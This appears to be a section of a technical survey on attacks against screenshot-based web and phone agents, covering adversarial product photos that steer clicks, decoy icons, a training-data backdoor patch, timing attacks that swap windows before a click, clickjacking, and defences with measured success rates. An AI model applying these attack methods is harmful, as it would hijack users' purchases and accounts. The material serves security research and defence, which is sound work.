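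On the example shopping page, Seller B's photo of the glass kettle has tag 8. Suppose Seller B alters the photo so that the model answers "click [8]". If the shop then re-sorts its results and the two kettles swap places, the glass kettle's photo gets tag 6 and the steel kettle gets tag 8, so the altered photo sends agents to Seller A. If a shop shows a product equally often in each of n places, with a different tag in each, an attack aimed at one number can succeed at most 1/n of the time, or 25% with four places.

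### Chameleon and the fixed number

A changing page makes attacks harder even when they don't rely on a tag. In *Realistic Environmental Injection Attacks on GUI Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker is an ordinary website user who uploads one image and can't predict where it will appear or what will be next to it. Their attack, Chameleon, aims to make the agent open the attacker's web address. It prepares the image on many simulated versions of the site and draws more of the model's attention to the part of the screen where the image appears. The image covered 4% to 10% of the screenshot, and the attacker needed white-box access to the model.

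The average success rate across six websites ranged from 16.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B to 50.1% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. When Zhang, Li and colleagues tried Aichberger and colleagues' method on the same changing pages, it succeeded only 5.8% to 11.1% of the time, depending on the model.

Unlike the command to open a web address, the command to click a product can change between page loads. Han and colleagues re-tested Chameleon with a click as its goal, using the tag that the attacker's item had on one reference page. The browser clicked the attacker's item in an average of 17.4% of attempts across four agent set-ups.

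The fixed number explains only part of this low score, because Chameleon did badly even on pages where the item had kept its place. Han and colleagues attribute this to its target, the model's full answer, which includes text that the agent's software discards. They also limited every attack to half the pixel change that Chameleon's creators had allowed. The clearest sign that a fixed number hurts the attack is that Chameleon did even worse when the item moved or its neighbours changed. On shopping sites, its success against the SeeAct agent then fell from 17.6% to 5.9%, averaged over five models.

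### Aiming at whichever tag the image receives

Han and colleagues designed their attack, WebMirage, to work when tag numbers change. The attacker prepares an image with white-box access to the agent's code and model. After that, the attacker controls only that image, such as a product photo or a profile picture, and can't change the page's code or text, the user's request or the running agent.

WebMirage treats the product positions on a results page as interchangeable. During preparation, the attacker's software builds many practice pages with the photo in different positions among different competing products. It recalculates the tags for each page, as the agent's software would, so the answer the attacker wants changes from page to page.

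Let ℓ(x) be the tag that the attacker's photo receives on page x. An attack with a fixed number looks for an image that raises

the average over pages x of P(the model answers 8 on page x)

WebMirage looks for an image that raises

the average over pages x of P(the model answers ℓ(x) on page x)

An image that simply makes the model favour the number 8 scores poorly on the second measure, because 8 is usually another element's tag. Dai and colleagues point out that the agent's own software will tag an altered advert like any other clickable element, which helps the attacker because the model then has to consider the advert when it chooses.

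WebMirage also targets only the few words in the model's answer that determine the click. This shortened the target from an average of 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

### Results on 2,250 tasks

Han and colleagues ran SeeAct and WebVoyager on tasks from 13 public websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Care.com. They swapped one picture on the page for an altered version in their own browser and never uploaded it, so no other visitor saw it. They also ran two versions of the VisualWebArena agent on its test shop.

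An attempt is one step in which the agent chooses among several items, and it succeeds only if the browser clicks the attacker's item. The researchers used only tasks that the agent had completed without an attack, and in which it had picked a different item, so each success means the photo changed the agent's choice.

| Agent | Chameleon with a fixed tag (%) | WebMirage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 16.7 | 90.0 |
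| WebVoyager | 17.9 | 85.4 |
| VisualWebArena, accessibility tree | 18.4 | 96.2 |
| VisualWebArena, tagged screenshot | 16.6 | 95.8 |
| Average | 17.4 | 91.9 |

Versions of EIA and VWA-Adv (the attack by Wu and colleagues) that the researchers had adapted to clicks did worse on average than Chameleon.

The two VisualWebArena results differ by 0.4 percentage points, or about two of 540 tasks, so drawing the numbers on the screenshot made practically no difference. Both versions of the agent receive the photo and answer with an identifier from a list. The results don't cover coordinate agents, so they don't show whether an agent without identifiers would be safer.

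All the averages above come from pages arranged the same way as those used to prepare the image. The next table adds SeeAct results for pages where the item had moved or had new neighbours. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over five models.

| Type of website | Chameleon, same arrangement | Chameleon, new arrangement | WebMirage, same arrangement | WebMirage, new arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
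| Shopping | 17.6 | 5.9 | 93.8 | 91.0 |
| Accommodation | 18.6 | 9.0 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Tutoring | 18.4 | 8.2 | 91.2 | 87.6 |
| Home services | 9.6 | 3.2 | 74.0 | 67.8 |

WebMirage lost only a few points. In a harder test with four suitable products on each page, its success fell to 80.0% when both the photo's place and the products around it changed.

A user would have little chance to notice the attack. When the altered item was on the screen but unrelated to the request, the agents chose it in only 1.8% to 3.0% of cases. When SeeAct chose the wrong item, it usually went on to finish the purchase or booking. Over whole tasks, the attack succeeded 86.9% of the time, and most later failures came from login pages, pop-ups and pages that didn't load.

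### Where the attack is weaker

Many of the requests had several acceptable answers. One user wanted a brightly coloured guitar that was "not too expensive", and four guitars on a page may fit that description. The altered photo then determines which seller gets the sale, and the user may still be satisfied. A request for the cheapest kettle would probably be harder to attack, because it has one right answer and the prices on the page contradict the attacker's choice. The lowest scores fit this pattern. They come from Care.com, the only home-services site in the test, where requests often depended on facts such as a babysitter's experience.

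The photos on Care.com were also smaller. In a separate test, average success was 97.4% when the altered photo covered 10% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 62.8% at 2%. The example shopping page has room for a kettle photo about 100 pixels square, which is 1.1% of the screen and smaller than any size in that test.

The main limit of these results is the choice of models. SeeAct and WebVoyager ran on five open models with 4 to 34 billion parameters, and the VisualWebArena agent ran on CogVLM, which is also open. All six are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. An image made for one of them worked 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on closely related models, such as a later version of the same model, but 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models from other families. Zhang, Li and colleagues found the same pattern with Chameleon, which transferred to some extent between models based on Qwen2-VL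 but never to or from LLaVA.

An attacker without access to a commercial model's weights would therefore have to make the image using an unrelated open model and hope it also works on the commercial one. Han and colleagues did find that the altered image made the attacker's answer more likely on every model they tried, even when it didn't change the click.

### Six random characters

WebMirage has to make the model write the right identifier, so Han and colleagues tried making the identifiers unpredictable. SeeAct normally labels its candidates with letters, but here the software gave every candidate a new six-character code at each step, so that item A might become D7F3C9. It used the same codes to turn the model's answer back into a click. Each character is one of 16 digits and letters, which gives 16⁶, or about 16.8 million, possible codes.

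Replacing ordinary labels with random codes reduced the attack success rate from 93.8% to 11.7% on 630 shopping tasks with each of five models. But accuracy on the same kind of task without an attack also fell, from 100% to 15.9%. It started at 100% because the researchers had kept only tasks that the agent completed with ordinary labels.

An agent that can't name the item it wants can't name the attacker's item either. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the codes did nothing except stop the model from naming its choice in most steps. It could then name its choice in 15.9% of steps, and if the photo still changed that choice 93.8% of the time, the attack success rate would be

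0.938 × 15.9% ≈ 14.9%

The measured rate was 11.7%, so the loss of accuracy could explain 78.9 of the 82.1 percentage points in the total drop, leaving about 3 for any real protection. The results vary more when the same calculation is done for each model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | ASR with letters | Accuracy with codes, no attack | ASR expected from lost accuracy alone | ASR measured with codes |
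|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 92.5 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 90.0 | 16.5 | 14.9 | 13.4 |
| MiniCPM-o | 93.8 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Phi-3 Vision | 94.3 | 29.4 | 27.7 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 98.2 | 17.5 | 17.2 | 10.2 |

For the LLaVA models and MiniCPM-o, the attack did about as well as the lost accuracy predicts. For Phi-3 Vision and Qwen2-VL, which handled the codes best, it did 10 and 7 points worse than predicted, respectively. This is only a hint of some real protection in models that can use random codes, because the calculation assumes that a model can write the attacker's code as easily as any other, and a model confused by the codes can also pick the attacker's item by chance.

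### Do stronger models cope with random codes?

Commercial models can handle such codes, at least in text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* tested six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on written summaries of web pages in which every element had an identifier. Accuracy stayed the same, at 97.8% to 100%, when random six-character codes replaced ordinary numbers. So the drop to 15.9% isn't an inevitable result of randomising, though these models didn't have to connect a code with a picture.

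The random codes also stopped the attack in that study. The attacker wrote a product review containing a fake list entry, such as a "Read More" button with the identifier of the real "Buy Now" button. This fooled the models in 33.3% to 100% of cases when the numbers were predictable. It never worked with random codes unless the researchers gave the attacker the right code, and then it worked in 60% to 100% of cases. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser used random identifiers and resisted the attack, while Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser numbered elements in sequence and were vulnerable.

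This protection may not extend to altered images. An attacker who fakes a list entry has to write down an identifier in advance, but an altered photo can work without one if it makes the product look like the best match, because the model will then look up the product's code itself. The pop-ups that said only "click here" worked despite random tags for much the same reason.

But WebMirage might instead depend on the order in which letters are assigned. If the software assigns them in page order, the second product on a practice page often gets the same letter, and training could adjust the photo to push the model towards that letter whenever the photo is in second place. Random codes would break this link between position and letter. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

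Shuffling short numbers would help to test whether randomising the tags protects against the attack. The software would assign the numbers 1 to 9 at random to the nine elements on the shopping page at each step. The model can write "7" as easily as before, so its accuracy should hardly change. If the attack success rate still fell sharply, the protection would be real. If it stayed near 90%, the photo must be changing the model's choice of product rather than its choice of number, and randomising would do little against it. The tags should keep their size and position, because Feng and colleagues found that these usually affect accuracy more than switching from letters to numbers does.

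A second useful test would be to try long codes with models that can use them on screenshots. Models might learn to do this through training, as LLaVA-1.5 learned to use ordinary tags when Yan and colleagues trained it. Han and colleagues suggest training to recover the lost accuracy, but leave open whether the protection would remain afterwards.

The attacker should also be allowed to adapt. The images in the experiment came from practice pages with ordinary labels, but an attacker who knew about the random codes could put them on the practice pages too. In a study of pop-up attacks, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues let an attacker revise each pop-up as many as ten times using feedback from the defence. The revised pop-ups succeeded in about 92% of runs, averaged over 21 combinations of agent and defence. Those attacks changed words and page design instead of pixels, but they show that a test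 against a fixed attack proves little about an attacker who adapts.

### Cleaning the images

A website or an agent can also try to destroy the perturbation before the image reaches the model. Han and colleagues applied three common treatments to every product image on the page, including those the attack had not altered. The weaker noise could change each pixel value by up to half as much as the attack did, and the stronger noise by up to the same amount.

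| Treatment | Accuracy without an attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 91.9 |
| JPEG compression | 89.3 | 75.2 |
| Slight blur | 100.0 | 82.5 |
| Weaker random noise | 90.2 | 81.4 |
| Stronger random noise | 58.5 | 45.7 |

Blurring was the only treatment that weakened the attack without reducing the agent's accuracy, and more than four in five attacks still succeeded. The stronger noise lowered the attack success rate further, but part of that drop came from the agent's lost accuracy. By the same calculation as before, the lost accuracy alone would have lowered the rate to about 54%, so the noise's direct effect on the attack accounts for roughly 8 points.

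Noise worked much better against Chameleon than against WebMirage. When Zhang, Li and colleagues added noise as strong as the weaker kind in the table to images on the social network RedNote, the attack's success rate fell from 60.8% to 11.8% against LLaVA-1.5 and from 26.4% to 1.1% against OS-Atlas, a model trained for interfaces. A likely reason is that Chameleon needs the model to write a complete web address exactly, while WebMirage needs only a short command.

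The noise also made photos visibly worse, which few shops would accept. An agent could avoid this by adding the noise only to its own copy of the screenshot, but it would still lose accuracy. An attacker who knows how the images will be treated can also prepare for it. Dai and colleagues found that their altered adverts worked less well at other screen resolutions, and proposed resizing and cropping the practice screenshots to fix this.

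### Why three other defences missed it

Han and colleagues also tested three defences that other researchers had built for web agents. None lowered the attack success rate by more than 5.4 percentage points.

*WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that searches a page's code for the kinds of content attackers have used before, such as pop-ups, forms and comments. A language model then checks whether each piece fits the rest of the page. The detector also looks for scripts that repaint pixels, but an altered product photo needs no script because it arrives as an ordinary image file where a product photo belongs. WebMirage still succeeded in 86.5% of attempts with this detector in place.

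The second defence is Wu and colleagues' caption check, which compares each image with its description. With the check in place, WebMirage still succeeded 90.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 7.5 points. WebMirage doesn't need a false description, because it can make the agent click a photo of a glass kettle that every caption correctly calls a glass kettle.

The third defence judges actions instead of content. For *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) had people label the risk of 4,939 actions on 193 websites and trained models to predict it. Following a link counts as safe, adding an item to the basket as low risk, and an action with serious financial consequences as high risk. The user chooses the risk level at which the agent must stop and ask. WebMirage's success rate stayed at 91.9% with this defence, because opening one product page carries the same risk as opening another.

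Such a guard could still stop the agent before it pays. The best version in that study recognised 76% of high-risk actions. But the user asked for a kettle and would see a request to buy one, so the warning helps only if the user checks which kettle it is.

A separate model that compares each action with the user's request has the same difficulty. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested one against Chameleon. In one setting, it lowered the attack's success rate from 43.8% to 36.4%, but it also blocked some harmless actions. Chameleon's visits to an unrelated website should be easier to catch than WebMirage's clicks.

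## Attacks on coordinate agents and on the delay before a click

Attackers can redirect a coordinate agent's clicks even though it has no tag numbers to guess and no candidate list to fill with false text, as pop-up attacks on screenshot-only agents showed. They can influence the position the model writes, or wait for the model to choose a position and then change what is there.

### Changing the position the model writes

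WebInject alters the pixels of a whole web page so that the model outputs an action the attacker chose in advance, such as a click at a particular point. Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) introduced it under the name *EnvInjection*. The attacker runs the page or has broken into it, so they can easily choose a screen position. They also need the model's weights, a list of requests that users are likely to make, and the sizes and colour profiles of common monitors.

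The colour profiles matter because each type of monitor slightly shifts the pixel values that the page sets, so a screenshot doesn't contain exactly those values. Earlier attacks designed for screenshots all failed when the researchers applied the same changes to the page itself. They therefore trained a neural network to imitate each monitor's shift and computed the perturbation through that network.

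Tests of the attack covered 712 web pages, 212 of them copies of real ones, and five open models of 4 to 11 billion parameters. The model wrote exactly the attacker's action in 96.3% to 97.5% of attempts, while pop-ups with written instructions succeeded in at most 34.5%. Rewording the user's request made little difference. In one test with Gemma 3, it lowered the rate from 98.8% to 95.7%.

Wang and colleagues didn't test closed models or agents that use tags. The boxes drawn for the tags would cover some of the altered pixels. A dishonest site owner also has simpler options, such as putting a harmful action behind an ordinary-looking button.

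An attacker without access to the agent's weights can add decoy icons to the screen. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* describes an automatic search for effective decoys. A vision-language model receives the screenshot, the instruction and the correct target, and suggests up to three icons and where to put them. Software then finds matching icons in a pool of real interface elements, rejecting any that would cover the target or look nearly identical to it. Each round tries three sets of icons, and the next round adds to the most promising set.

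The table shows results after five rounds, using decoys that the researchers developed against UI-TARS. The test used 885 screenshots, leaving out those that a model got wrong without decoys.

| Model | Missed the target, random icons (%) | Missed the target, chosen decoys (%) | Clicked a decoy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.4 | 51.7 | 23.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.6 | 33.0 | 23.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2 | 22.2 | 15.3 |

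A miss is enough to disrupt a task, but an attacker who wants a particular click needs the model to click a decoy. The rates are cumulative, so Claude counts as misled if any of up to 15 edited screenshots made it miss. After the first three screenshots, the rate was only 7.0%. An advertiser who has to publish one version and can't watch the agent's clicks would probably succeed less often than the table suggests.

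The attacker needs to know the agent's next step and what the screen looks like, but doesn't need access to the target model, since decoys developed against GUI-Owl worked about as well on every model as those developed against UI-TARS. The researchers edited screenshots instead of live pages, so they could put icons in places that no seller or advertiser controls.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisualTrap*, attacked the training data instead. In 10% of the grounding examples, they added a 20-by-20-pixel patch of noise to the screenshot and replaced the correct position with the patch's. The model learned to give the patch's position whenever the patch was on the screen, regardless of which element it was asked to find.

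On a standard grounding test, the backdoor attack worked 94.1% of the time with the smaller of two Qwen2-VL models and 94.8% with the larger. Without the patch, both models were about as accurate as models trained on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

The attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights, the user's task or a screen position, because the patch works like a tag that the attacker places. But they have to get the altered examples into a developer's training data or publish a model that others build on, and later get the patch onto the user's screen, for instance in a product photo. In one example, an agent that would have ignored a cookie notice clicked "Accept All" because the patch was on that button.

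Further training on clean phone and web tasks didn't remove the backdoor, which still worked in 72.5% to 98.4% of cases. It worked less often on desktop screens, at 39.0% and 41.6% for the two models when GPT-4o did the planning. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because desktop screens have a higher resolution, and the model shrinks large images, which distorts the patch.

### When the screen changes after the screenshot

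A click can go wrong even when the model chooses the right position, because the page may change while the model is working. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a program checks whether a user may open a file and then opens it by name. If an attacker replaces the file between those two steps, the program opens a file it never checked. A screen position has the same weakness, because it refers to whatever is there when the click happens.

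Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, express the problem as

Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

Here a is the action, s₁ is the page when the agent observes it, s₂ is the page when the agent acts, and Bind gives the element or value that the action refers to.

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay before a click on ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23, while a new window takes only tens of milliseconds to appear. If an agent carries out several actions from one screenshot, the screenshot is even more out of date for the later ones.

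This can happen without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues show the Forbes home page loading normally and then displaying an advert over part of the area an agent was about to click.

### One layout shift, three designs

Suppose an agent on the example shopping page has chosen the steel kettle's button at (412, 238). While the model is working, a row of sponsored kettles loads above the others and pushes them down 150 pixels. The steel kettle's button is now at (412, 388), and a sponsored kettle's button is at (412, 238).

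A coordinate agent and an agent that stored a box for tag 7 both click the old position and add the sponsored kettle to the basket. Only a tag tied to the live element still leads to the steel kettle, as it did when the banner grew.

Other changes have different results:

| Change after the screenshot | Stored coordinate | Tag tied to a box centre | Tag tied to a live element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored row loads above | Wrong kettle | Wrong kettle | Right kettle |
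| Sign-up window covers the button | Clicks the window | Clicks the window | Error, with Selenium |
| Page deletes the button | Clicks whatever is there | Clicks whatever is there | Error |
| Price rises from £18 to £30 | Right kettle, wrong price | Right kettle, wrong price | Right kettle, wrong price |
| Page reuses the button for the glass kettle | Wrong kettle | Wrong kettle | Wrong kettle |

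A live reference can't protect against changes to the element itself, which could include the address to which the button sends the order.

Jiang and colleagues found this pattern when they tested ten open-source agents on nine pages of their own and five real websites. Five of these 14 cases involved layout changes, including the rotating promotions on the eBay and Amazon home pages. WebVoyager, browser-use and Agent-E, which act on elements, passed all five, while the other seven agents failed all five. One of those seven, Midscene, reads the page's structure but clicks by position, so it is the closest match to an agent that uses tags with stored boxes.

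All ten agents failed the other nine cases, in which a value changed or a time limit expired. In one, the user let the agent spend up to $600 on a ticket, and the price rose from $500 to $700 before the agent clicked. Some of these cases measure slowness more than security. In two, the agent had to report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, which changes every few seconds, so an agent that takes ten seconds to answer will often give an outdated price.

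### Attacks from other programs and apps

In those tests, the attacker controlled the page and could schedule changes to it. Xu studied an attacker whose program runs on the same desktop as the agent, with an ordinary user's rights. The program made its change one second after each screenshot. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the click reached the attacker's window or, for the invisible layer, sent the order form to the attacker. Each figure comes from 45 trials.

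| What appears after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window over the whole screen | 66.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| A small window over the "Place Order" button | 100.0 | 57.8 | 0.0 |
| An invisible layer over the web page | 100.0 | 91.1 | 100.0 |

The small window's results varied because Xu had placed it where Claude usually clicked. The other two models tended to click lower, and Qwen missed the window by 5 to 20 pixels. To avoid such misses, an attacker would have to learn where each model tends to click, which is the closest equivalent in this attack to learning a tag number. Tags with stored boxes would make the click position easier to predict, because the software clicks the centre of the box whichever model chose the tag.

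A real attacker would also have to detect or guess when the agent takes its screenshot. A program that already runs with the user's rights can often do harm without the agent, for example by sending clicks itself.

An attacker has more to gain on Android, because the system isolates apps from one another but an agent can operate all of them. In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) built an app that needs no sensitive permissions. In their example, the user asks the agent to write a note in this app. While the model is working, the app brings a shopping app to the front, with its "Purchase" button where the "new note" button was. The agent taps that position and buys something.

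The attacker has to know where the button is in the other app and roughly how long the agent takes, and can measure both beforehand on a similar phone. The delay ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds across six agents, and redirecting a single tap worked every time. The attacker could also chain several taps, because an agent that finds itself in the wrong app often returns to the first one and tries again. Confirmation dialogs stopped the attack until the researchers made them seem part of the task, for example by presenting a deletion as clearing a cache. The agents then approved them every time.

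### Looking again before the click

The obvious defence is to check the screen again just before clicking. Xu compares the area around the click, the rest of the screen and the list of open windows with their state at the time of the screenshot. The check takes less than 0.1 seconds. With Claude, it stopped every attack that used a visible window, in 180 trials, and raised no false alarms in 30 runs without an attack.

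The check stopped almost none of the attacks that used an invisible layer, because the pixels and the list of windows stayed the same. It may also be too sensitive for ordinary web pages, since it cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the click area change noticeably. On a full-HD screen, that is about 4,100 pixels, the area of a moving advert 64 pixels square. The banner on the example shopping page covers 8.3% of the screen, so the agent could rarely click anything if the banner were animated.

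Jiang and colleagues instead monitor the page's code and layout while the model is working. If either changes, their software cancels the action and alerts the user. They added it to an OpenAI sample agent that had failed all 14 test cases, and the agent then made no wrong move in ten runs of each case. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions had no effect.

This monitor could detect an invisible layer added to the page, but it might miss an existing layer that only changes its style, because it ignores most style changes. It can't detect another program's window. It also reacts to harmless changes, such as an advert refreshing, so a hostile site could stop the agent from acting by changing constantly.

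Even after a clean check, about 0.13 seconds pass before the click. An attacker who schedules one change has to hit that interval without knowing when the model will finish. If the model's working time is spread evenly between a and b seconds, and the remaining interval lasts w seconds, the attacker's best chance is

w / (b − a)

For a model that takes 10 to 15 seconds, the formula gives 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In practice, the attack succeeded in two of 1,000 trials with a fixed time and three of 1,000 with a random one. An agent with a more regular working time would be easier to hit: if the time varied by only half a second, the formula would give 26%.

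Operating systems solve the file problem by combining the check and the use in one step. Jiang and colleagues propose the same for browsers. The agent would send its click with a condition, such as that the button has the expected identity and position, and the browser would click only if the condition still held. Browsers don't currently offer this to agents.

### Screens that mislead from the start

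Checking for changes doesn't help if the agent's first screenshot is already misleading. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, treat misleading screenshots and the timing problem as forms of one weakness. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. In the visual version, an agent clicks an element other than its model's intended target. The cause can be a grounding error, a change after the screenshot or a doctored screenshot.

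They demonstrated the last of these on a security team's control panel. Software swapped the images of the "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials" buttons in the screenshot. A model that chose the harmless "Acknowledge Alert" button would then give the position of the reset button. They didn't run a model, but they confirmed that a click there opened the dialog for resetting credentials.

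The attacker must already control the agent's software, and could use it to send that click without running the model. The swap mainly makes the click look like an ordinary mistake in the log. Tags wouldn't prevent this attack, since the same attacker could swap two entries in the table that links tags to elements.

Their defence is a separate classifier that examines a small picture of the click target and the model's stated reasoning, and blocks the click if either looks dangerous. On 260 screenshots of professional software, the best version blocked 87.4% of simulated wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of correct ones. It would be little help with the two kettles, because their buttons look the same and are equally harmless.

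It would probably also miss clickjacking, in which a page hides one action behind the button for another. Jones and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's Operator agent with a page whose only visible button said "Enter the blog". The button was aligned with a hidden form on another site, where the user was logged in. When the user asked for a summary of the latest post, Operator clicked the button and triggered a simulated payment without asking for confirmation. They demonstrated this once and gave no success rate, and OpenAI has since added protections.

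Jones and colleagues call the hidden-form attack a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, but the form was there before the agent looked, so comparing the page when the agent looked and when it clicked would show no change. Tying the tag to the live button would help only if the hidden form covered the button, because Selenium would then report the obstruction. The researchers recommend requiring the user to log in again for payments and account changes, however confident the agent is.
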